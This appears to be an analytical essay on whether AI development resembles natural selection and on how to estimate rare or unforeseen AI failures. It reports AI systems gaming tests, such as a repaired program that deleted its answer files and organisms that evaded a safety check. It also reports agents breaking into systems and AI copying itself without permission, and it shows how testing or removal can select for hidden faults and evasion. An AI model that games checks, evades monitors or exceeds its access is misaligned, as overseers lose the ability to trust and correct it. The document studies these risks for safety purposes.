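Gradient descent on a single model is not natural selection, because there is no population. Suppose a model has one parameter, *x*, and its loss is (*x* − 3)². At *x* = 0 the slope of the loss is −6, so moving downhill by a tenth of the slope's size brings *x* to 0.6. An evolutionary method would instead make several copies with random changes to *x*, such as −0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, measure each copy's loss and keep the best. Both methods get close to 3 if repeated enough times, but gradient descent calculates which way to move, whereas selection requires testing alternatives. This difference matters more when a model has billions of parameters, because one calculation gives a direction for all of them.

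The two processes can still produce similar results. In the simple model of specification gaming, a shortcut took over because each round multiplied every method's share of the attempts by its success rate. This follows the selection term of the Price equation exactly. However, the population consisted of attempts made by a single AI model.

### Evolutionary search over programs

Some AI researchers deliberately set up a population. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. One of the programs it produced multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

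The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the same year, applies this kind of search to coding agents. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. An agent that does well can then become a parent itself. Because the agents are programs for writing programs, a better agent may also be better at producing its successors. Zhang and colleagues reported that the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

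Both systems meet Lewontin's conditions. But a language model proposes changes that look promising, so their mutations are not random, and people choose the tests. Boudry compares the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder. He contrasts it with Tierra, an older experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for a computer's memory and processing time. Nobody chose which programs to favor in Tierra, and the population came to include parasites that exploited other programs, and then parasites of those parasites.

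### Developers, users and old outputs

Commercial AI models also vary, and the more useful ones attract more users and imitators. Hendrycks compares them to web browsers. Chrome spread because people liked it, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft now builds its own browser, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome. He thinks AI systems will probably meet the condition of variation, and that they "straightforwardly" meet the other two.

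Boudry and Friederich accept that the minimal conditions hold, but they think a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest biological cases, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents and differ from them slightly, by chance. AI companies take ideas from all their competitors, redesign large parts of their systems at once, and have some idea of what each change will do. The source of variation in AI is also unclear. Complex cells miscopy at most about one DNA letter in ten billion, and computers also copy files very accurately, so most variation in AI presumably comes from people or AI systems trying to improve something. Biologists' knowledge of blind selection may therefore be of little use for understanding AI development.

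In the fourth process, language models write text, and some of it ends up in the data for later models, which learn to imitate it. Hendrycks counts this as a form of retention and warns that it could pass bad habits from one generation to the next. A trait can pass between models in this way even when the text looks harmless. In the experiment with lists of numbers, a model told to be "evil" wrote lists that later made another model misaligned.

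Selection also requires that the trait affect which texts developers reuse. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's replies contain a certain phrase, people repost those replies three times as often as others, and the next model learns only from reposted replies. The phrase will appear in 3/(3 + 99), or about 3 per cent, of the next model's replies. After five generations its share will be 71 per cent, although no developer chose the phrase. If people repost replies regardless of the phrase, its share will change only by chance. Real training data also includes a great deal of human writing, which would make the phrase spread much more slowly.

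| Process | Variation | Heredity | Reproduction depends on the variation | Evolution by natural selection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on one model | No, there is one version at a time | Yes, each version is a small change to the last | No | No |
| AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes, new programs are edited versions of old ones | Yes, through test scores | Yes, but people set the tests |
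| Choice among models by developers and users | Yes | Partly, since companies redesign models and copy rivals | Yes, along with price and marketing | In a loose sense |
| Model outputs in later training data | Yes | Partly, since later models imitate some habits | Only if a habit affects which texts developers reuse | Sometimes |

### Why interaction is not enough

Evolution happens when the make-up of a population changes because some members leave more copies than others. Interacting with many users and other systems is not enough to make AI evolve, although people sometimes argue that it is. Conversations alone leave a deployed chatbot's parameters unchanged. If its developer later trains it on some of those conversations, the chatbot has learnt, just as a person who changes after meeting a thousand people has learnt.

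Whether something has evolved also depends on which population we consider. In the naming game, 24 agents settled on a letter by remembering what had worked. The same 24 agents were there at the end, with only their memories changed, so the agents had not evolved. The letters are a better candidate, since they differed, agents passed them on, and those that produced more matches spread. Similarly, a group of agents may develop customs that evolve, as human societies do, without any change in the underlying models.

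### Stories from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what happened when people ran evolutionary processes on computers.

In 1994 Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of walking, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs, or perhaps a snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and stiff and scored well by falling over. Some added a somersault to get further. Sims had to give each creature time to fall before he began measuring its speed.

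Another experiment evolved repairs for faulty programs and rewarded the programs whose output came closest to the correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly achieved perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring program then gave full marks to every program it tested.

In the third case, digital organisms evolved ways around a safety measure. Charles Ofria was studying how the organisms cope with frequent mutations, and he did not want them to become faster at copying themselves. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test gave every organism the same inputs, and Ofria found that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received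 those inputs. When he varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so a mutant had a fair chance of passing the test and copying itself quickly afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking the copying speed of each line of descent in the main population and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

These stories prove that an evolutionary search can satisfy a test in ways its designer neither wanted nor foresaw. This has happened in robotics, program repair, physics and lens design. We can't tell from them how often it happens, because we don't know how many experiments went as planned. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90, and selected 32 as "greatest hits". If the 90 stories came from 1,000 experiments, 9 per cent produced a story, but if they came from 100,000, fewer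 than one in a thousand did.

Some of the bias runs the other way. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix such a bug and never publish it, so the scientific literature leaves out many cases. A better study would ask researchers to write down their expectations first, then count the surprises in every run, including those that occur after a repair. Ofria's story is unusually informative about surprises after a repair because he changed his test once and the organisms got round it again.

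### Did humans escape their training?

One argument from evolution applies even if AI does not evolve. Natural selection favored humans who left more descendants, yet people use contraception, adopt unrelated children and devote their lives to music. Similarly, training an AI system for one goal may produce a system that pursues a different one.

Some people also predict a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI system's abilities could improve very suddenly in many fields at once, while the methods that had kept its goals acceptable stopped working. They compare this to the history of humans, who lived for a very long time without remarkable technology and then built civilisation very quickly by evolutionary standards.

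Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. In most animals, he says, what an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genes reach the next generation. A brain that makes two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment to the genes. Culture let people pass on some of what they had learnt. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope estimates, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, the leap came when humans stopped losing nearly all their learning. AI developers have no comparable loss to eliminate, since they put most of their computing power into training one large model and then keep the result.

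Pope also rejects the comparison between human and AI goals. Every brain learns afresh from its own rewards, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs on different data than one system trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. We can therefore learn little from their different behaviour about what one trained model will do in new surroundings. He compares evolution to a car manufacturer whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers would never do that, so they have nothing to learn from the explosions.

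Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because some part of the mechanism always differs. A commenter on the LessWrong version, apparently Pope, insists that one case can be evidence about another only if the two have similar causes, however similar they look.

Other critics dispute the biology. Animals do pass on what they have learnt, for example when the young imitate their parents, so the bottleneck was never as tight as Pope's estimate assumes. We also don't know enough about why culture began to advance rapidly in one species to rule out something similar in AI. And AI has its own bottleneck, because what a model works out in one conversation is usually lost when the conversation ends.

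Pope seems right that the size of the human leap is a poor guide to the size of any leap in AI. The two levels of learning he compares differ by a factor of a billion, and nobody has identified a comparable gap in how companies build models. But *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* allows for fast progress by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own training data, so its conclusion is less reassuring than its title may suggest.

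Emergent misalignment is now better evidence about AI goals than human evolution is. The experiment that made GPT-4o malicious by training it on insecure code used gradient descent on a language model, so the objection that evolution and AI training work by different mechanisms doesn't apply to it. The analogy with human evolution might have led someone to expect that training could change a system's goals in unintended ways, but not to expect malice in particular.

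### Will competition make AI selfish?

The other argument, from Hendrycks, does depend on AI evolving. He claims that natural selection usually leads to selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between armies may let natural selection shape AI more than its designers do. If so, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build well-behaved ones.

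A lion that kills another male's cubs is "selfish" in this sense because the behaviour spreads his genes at the others' expense, whatever his motives. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agents never to break the law and another that tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents have all the options the first company's agents have, and a few more. If some of those extra options are profitable and the penalties are small, the second company will grow and others will copy it. He expects people to hand more decisions over time to whichever agents get results, and to check them less. Eventually AI systems would help design their successors, producing many generations in the time humans take to produce one.

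Cooperation evolves in nature too, but mostly between relatives or between individuals that can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity will protect humans, who are not related to AI systems and may one day have little to offer them.

This argument uses the word "selfish" broadly. Hendrycks says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI. The spread of such systems does harm humans to some extent. But by the same standard tractors were selfish, since they spread and put farm workers out of work. It is easy to agree that competition favours technology that is selfish in this broad sense, but that does not mean the technology will deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

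Boudry and Friederich answer with the example of domestication. Farmers have put cattle and dogs through severe selection for thousands of years, and the animals became tamer because farmers bred from the docile ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that companies, customers and regulators likewise want AI systems that are helpful and obedient, so competition favors those traits. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing to survive, could become as selfish as wild animals and far more dangerous.

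The domestication analogy depends on what the breeder can see. A farmer can tell which bull charges at people, and users can tell whether an assistant is polite, but they can less easily tell whether it is flattering them or has hidden a mistake. In the Price equation, retraining a flattering assistant makes the second term negative, but the developer can do this only after noticing the flattery.

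### What evolutionary biologists say

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Szathmáry is known for his work with John Maynard Smith on *major transitions*, the rare events in which new units of evolution arose, as when single cells combined into animals. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, the three researchers suggest that evolvable AI could be another such transition.

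Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a *breeder* scenario, in which people control which systems reproduce, from an *ecosystem* scenario, in which nobody does. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. But Müller and his colleagues don't find the breeder scenario very safe, because people are breeding AI for intelligence, which might help it escape, whereas breeding cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs did not help them escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they also argue that a system need not be very intelligent to do harm, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

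Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster and no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate does not come with intelligence, and arises only if somebody programs it or blind selection produces it over thousands of generations. The example is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also a product of human selection and training, and they used general programming skills to get into systems that nobody had told them to enter. They had not evolved a drive to survive, but they were harder to control than a chess program.

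The two sides also disagree about who the breeders are. Anyone can copy and modify an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters the developer has published. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like an ecosystem than a farm, since some users will select for attention-grabbing behaviour and others for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry answers that thousands of people with different aims also bred dogs, and they produced many kinds of dog rather than a single selfish type. A criminal who breeds an AI system for crime is dangerous, but he is still a breeder and gets the behaviour he selects for.

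That seems right, but it leaves out traits that help with nearly every aim. Fraudsters, spammers and hackers, for example, all have reason to prefer software that avoids detection. Dog breeders who wanted hunters, guards and companions had no common reason to prefer dogs that were good at escaping.

Boudry adds that newer models score better on alignment tests, and that companies retrain models that deceive people. In their letter *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that developers can evaluate such complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but say it could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

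Copying alone would not be enough for AI agents to evolve. As Boudry and Friederich point out, most computer viruses spread without mutating, so they don't evolve. An agent that only made exact copies of its parameters wouldn't evolve either. But if it also copied its notes and instructions, and changed them as it went along, its copies would differ in ways that they could pass on.

### What the evolutionary view adds

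Calling AI development "evolution" often adds nothing to a forecast. If one model is cheaper and better than another, we can predict that customers will switch without using Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. If developers reward a model for passing tests, we can already predict from learning theory that it may cheat to pass them. The evolutionary view makes a different prediction when a trait spreads even though no customer prefers it and no training signal rewards it.

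Safety tests can increase the share of AI agents with hidden faults. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of an agent. 70 misbehave openly, 28 are safe, and two misbehave only in situations that the test doesn't include. The developer discards the 70, and the share of versions with a hidden fault rises from 2 per cent to two in 30, or about 7 per cent. If the next hundred versions are copies of the survivors with small changes, about seven will start with hidden faults instead of two. Another round of the same test will remove any new open faults and leave the hidden ones. This happens without anyone rewarding an agent for hiding a fault, and Ofria's organisms came to "play dead" by the same process. Developers should still test, but they have reason to change the tests between rounds and to look for faults by other means, such as examining the model's internal activity.

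The difference would be greatest if AI systems were copying themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues predict that any imperfect attempt to eradicate them would select for the ability to survive it. Suppose a million copies of a program are running, and 100 of them have a heritable change that makes them harder to detect. Each round, a removal tool deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the changed ones, and every survivor then makes enough copies to become ten:

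| Rounds | Ordinary copies | Changed copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 99,990 | 500 | 100,490 |
| 2 | 9,999 | 2,500 | 12,499 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 12,500 | 13,500 |
| 4 | 100 | 62,500 | 62,600 |

After two rounds, someone watching only the total would think the tool had almost solved the problem. By the fourth round, the population is growing about fivefold each round, and nearly all of it can withstand the tool. No copy has learnt anything, and there is no market for the program. But the forecast depends on the difference being heritable. If the 100 copies had survived only because their computers happened to be switched off, their descendants would be as easy to delete as the rest.

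Boudry accepts that trying to eradicate feral AI would select for evasion, but he expects a long arms race that neither side finally wins. He notes that defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits in a footnote that humans helped wipe out many large animals, but he thinks feral AI would face opposition from well-behaved AI. The outcome would depend on how fast each side can change, and we may not learn much about this from computer viruses, because most of them cannot rewrite themselves intelligently.

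Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can do little with the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. The Price equation suggests what to measure. An investigator who found unauthorised copies of an agent would need to record how the copies differ, whether those differences are inherited, and whether they affect how many further copies each one makes. If the differences are not inherited, deleting the copies faster than they multiply will be enough. If they are, the investigator should also check how the surviving copies differ from the deleted ones, because a falling total could be misleading.

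## How much surprise should we expect?

An investigator who searches for unauthorised copies of an agent and finds none has not proved that there are none, and a developer whose model passes every test has not proved that it never fails. But both can calculate how much trouble a clean record still allows. If a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, independently of the other uses, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 10,000 tests, that chance falls to 5 per cent when

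(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05

which gives a *p* of 0.03 per cent. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run of 10,000 would be a piece of luck that happens less than one time in 20. For other large values of *n* the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some of those surgeons claimed to have had no deaths or complications in their series of operations. The paper took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and advised using it for more than 30 cases. A surgeon with 60 patients and no deaths can rule out a death rate above 5 per cent, but not one of 4 per cent.

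AI developers have far more test cases than surgeons have patients, but their models are also used far more often. If people use a model 100 million times, a failure rate of 0.03 per cent produces 30,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one failure, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

### A ceiling is not a forecast

The figure of 30,000 is the most that the tests allow, at 95 per cent confidence. Anyone who wants a best guess must also decide what to believe about the failure rate before the first test, which statisticians call a *prior*. Several priors claim to assume nothing. Laplace's, from the eighteenth century, treats every failure rate as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the results. Another common choice adds half of each. A third approach uses real information, such as one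 failure in 100,000 uses of similar earlier models:

| Method | Estimated failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | at most 0.03% | at most 30,000 |
| One imaginary failure and one success | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Half an imaginary failure and half a success | 0.005% | 5,000 |
| Earlier models' record added to the tests | 0.0009% | 900 |

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for the last approach, partly because the supposedly neutral priors conflict with one another. It concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative", warning that a cautious upper bound can backfire when used in a further calculation.

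Adding up several upper bounds can overstate the total risk. Suppose a developer checks for ten kinds of failure in the same 10,000 tests and sees none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03 per cent for each kind, and the ten bounds add up to 0.3 per cent. But the developer has seen no failures of any kind, so the bound on all ten together is still 0.03 per cent, and the sum is ten times too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also criticises the rule because its pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities.

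The candid estimate of 900 is a good guess only if the new model resembles the earlier ones.

### The chance that the next failure is a new kind

The rule of three applies to a failure that we can name but have never seen. We can use a log of past incidents to roughly estimate how often to expect kinds of failure that nobody has named. Suppose a company has sorted 1,000 incidents into types, and 50 of them are the only incident of their type. Then the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed this estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

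The log can be used to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet recorded. Suppose we pick one of the 1,000 incidents at random and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been new to the company only if no other incident shared its type, which is true of 50 of them. The latest incident therefore had a 5 per cent chance of being new when it arrived, and the next one should have almost the same chance.

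The rate falls as the log grows and includes more of the rare types. Alexander Steven Corbet, who had trapped butterflies in British Malaya for two years, asked in the early 1940s how many new species he would find in another two years. For a second sample as large as the first, the estimate is the number of types seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. If the company's log has 50 types seen once, 20 seen twice, 8 seen three times and a few very common ones, the company should expect about 38 new types in its next 1,000 incidents.

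### When the future stops resembling the past

Both calculations assume that past and future uses are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the 10,000 tests are 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests would, and the bound would then be closer to 3 per cent than to 0.03 per cent.

The first assumption fails most obviously when a developer changes the parameters to make a new model. The old model's clean record is then evidence about the new one only as far as the two behave alike, just as we learn little about 2-2 Life from a thousand runs of 3-3 Life. The assumption can also fail when a model gets new tools, even if its parameters stay the same. A model that could only write text has never deleted a customer's files, but only because it had no way to do so.

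An estimate based on ordinary use can also be far too low when users look for failures. Suppose one prompt in ten million makes a model misbehave. Ordinary users will cause about ten failures in 100 million uses, which the developer may never notice. Then somebody finds such a prompt and posts it online, and 100,000 people try it, causing about 100,000 failures. The model has not changed, and the estimate of ten was correct for ordinary users.

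A developer can partly correct the estimates by starting a new log after each change and giving the new model to a small group of users first. This doesn't correct for the difference in scale between a small trial and a full release.

### Forecasting a model's rarest failures

The rule of three uses only passes and failures, so it doesn't distinguish a model that nearly failed 50 times from one that never came close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model's replies are partly random, so a query it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query gets a harmful answer on any one attempt its *elicitation probability*. They can estimate it by asking the same question many times, or calculate the chance of one particular reply from the probabilities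 the model assigns to each word.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. In a larger collection of queries, the worst one will tend to be worse, and Jones and colleagues found that it gets worse in a regular way. They forecast it in four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small sample.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
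3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter at full release, such as one query in 100,000.

The straight line has a simple consequence. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's probability by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is one half, which amounts to taking the square root of the probability each time:

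| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 32% |

A developer who tried each of the first 100 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But 100,000 queries of the same kind would probably include one that caused a failure about a third of the time.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The largest values in samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and a straight line fits one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues argue informally that this pattern should apply here, but the main support is that the forecasts often worked.

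### How good were the forecasts?

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided the queries into small samples and larger sets that represented full release, then tried to use the small samples to forecast results on the larger sets for four versions of Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time.

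Across all sample sizes, the average forecast was off by a much larger factor, about 50. A simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries was off by a factor of about 250. Forecasts from samples of 1,000 were far more accurate than those from samples of 100. Since most forecasts were reasonably close, some of the others must have been wrong by factors of hundreds or more. But these probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average gap between forecast and truth was under two percentage points. The method was also safer, underestimating the worst query 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the simpler method.

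A more realistic test counted any reply that contained a key piece of the dangerous information, rather than requiring one particular sentence. In the important cases, no query in the small sample worked more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The forecast predicted this in 75 per cent of those cases.

Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in business, medicine and other fields, and measured how often each led a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were fairly accurate here too. The researchers acknowledge that a model that picks such an answer might not act on it.

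Many queries that are each unlikely to elicit a harmful reply can together make one likely. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-50,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one will. A developer who looked only at the worst query would miss this combined risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast it separately. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

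The method fits its line to only ten queries from each sample, so one unusual query can tilt it. It has also never been tested on a real release. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for sets of queries up to about a thousand times the size of the sample, while companies handle billions of queries a day. They drew the sample and the larger sets from the same source, so they did not test what happens when attackers adapt to the model. Like Howe's warning signs during training, the method requires someone to name the behaviour first.

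### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have also tried to predict how quickly AI will improve, and their past errors roughly indicate how wrong new forecasts may be. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and *superforecasters*, people who have forecast other subjects very accurately. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on a benchmark of hard programming problems. According to its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

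The gap is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the report. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, with none solving more than one, and GPT-5.2 added two to that total. Still, the forecast was much too low, since what it predicted for 2030 happened within months.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a later survey. It asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time human experts need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

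In 2022 the institute also held a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. The institute's account of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, mentions a still-open question: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

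Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the previous 18 months and came to a similar conclusion. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts did better but still underestimated it, as he did himself. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. He thinks someone who expected what those leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

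### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-documented forecast that predicted events too early is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate its own development. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, though adding detail makes any story less likely to come true in full. Its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing.

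The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, it had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate), however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

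*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raises the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. The team had removed older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had been far too fast, so the higher estimate does not necessarily mean that AI sped up. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In the first grading, counting each prediction separately rather than averaging by category gave a mean of 75 per cent, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

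Other people were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* includes two forecasts of events that did not happen. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

Forecasters can overestimate progress on one measure and underestimate it on another. In a survey about 2025, the average forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88 per cent, and the actual score was 81. The same forecasters expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says they overshot on benchmarks, while AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls them about right. Both descriptions are fair, since the seven-point error on the benchmark is small compared with the twofold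 error on revenue.

AI progress has mostly been somewhere between what the typical expert and the boldest forecasters predicted. It would be useful to know how often predictions given a probability of, say, 70 per cent come true, but many published records do not include probabilities. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, we cannot tell how bold the predictions were, so we cannot tell whether 33 hits is a good result.

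These records also cover only questions that somebody thought to ask. No survey included a question about whether agents would set up their own message boards during a test, so that event does not count as a missed forecast.

### Can we estimate surprises of an unknown kind?

One of AI 2027's errors was about behaviour rather than speed. It predicted that 2025 would bring no unprovoked incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. Then Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The team calls this a potential counterexample because users had prompted some of the behaviour but not all of it. The details were bizarre, but chatbots had said appalling things in public before.

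As with emergent misalignment, the answer depends on how broadly we define the kinds. Suppose that 40 of the 50 one-off incidents in the company's log were different ways of cheating on tests. If the company files each way as a separate type, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is 5 per cent. If it files them all under "cheats on tests", only ten one-off incidents remain, and the chance is 1 per cent. On these figures, four out of five incidents that would be new under the narrow types would fall under a heading the company already has.

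So we can roughly estimate how often the second sort of surprise will occur without knowing what it will be. The same approach works for whole models. If a company has released 20 models and three of them did something that fitted none of the company's existing categories, Laplace's method gives a chance of (3 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 18 per cent, that the next one will too.

Such an estimate is probably too low, because people have to notice an incident before they can log it, and they are least likely to notice kinds they have no name for. The OpenAI staff who repaired the service after the agents broke it saw the agents' messages but did not know what they meant. Hindsight can lower the count further, so a company should set its categories before a release.

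How often new kinds of incident appear is also a poor guide to how much harm the next one will do. Even if the first 99 kinds were trivial, the hundredth may be a disaster, and the log contains no example from which to estimate its harm.

### An allowance for the unknown

Some forecasters add a general allowance for errors they cannot list. The *AI 2027* team used a mathematical model to estimate when AI would surpass human programmers. The model's median estimate was December 2028, but Lifland kept his own estimate at 2030 because he suspected the model had flaws he didn't know about. He now considers 2030 the better estimate, although neither date has arrived. He also adds time for unknown errors to the estimate from the team's newer model, but less, because the team has tested that model more thoroughly.

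His colleague Brendan Halstead adjusts the probabilities. The new model gives a 70 per cent chance that by January 2030 a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. Halstead feels this is too confident, partly because of unknown unknowns, and lowers the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. One way to get the same numbers is to assume a 20 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the event has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2035. The 2030 figure is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 per cent.

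Kokotajlo adds no such allowance. He was struck that three methods of extrapolation gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same mistake could affect all three methods, as it could with five copies of one AI model voting on a document.

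The case for allowing for surprise is that a forecast can get several important things right and still fail. Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" forecast of when very advanced AI would arrive is an example. According to a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong edition of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power they would get for the money. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate compounds to an improvement of less than fourfold and the second to about 240-fold. This error, together with a few smaller ones in the same direction, ruined the forecast.

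But Cotra had said she was least sure about algorithms, so the type of the main error was predictable. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have accounted for it better than a vague allowance for error in everything.

Critics can object that an allowance for the unknown will justify any conclusion. Suppose a careful analysis gives a 1 per cent chance of some disaster. Someone who fears the disaster says that the analysis has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and that, if so, the disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening. The total rises to almost 11 per cent, nearly all of it from figures that nobody has measured. Someone less worried can accept the same 20 per cent, assume that the disaster is impossible if the analysis is wrong, and get a total of 0.8 per cent, though neither person has learnt anything new about the disaster.

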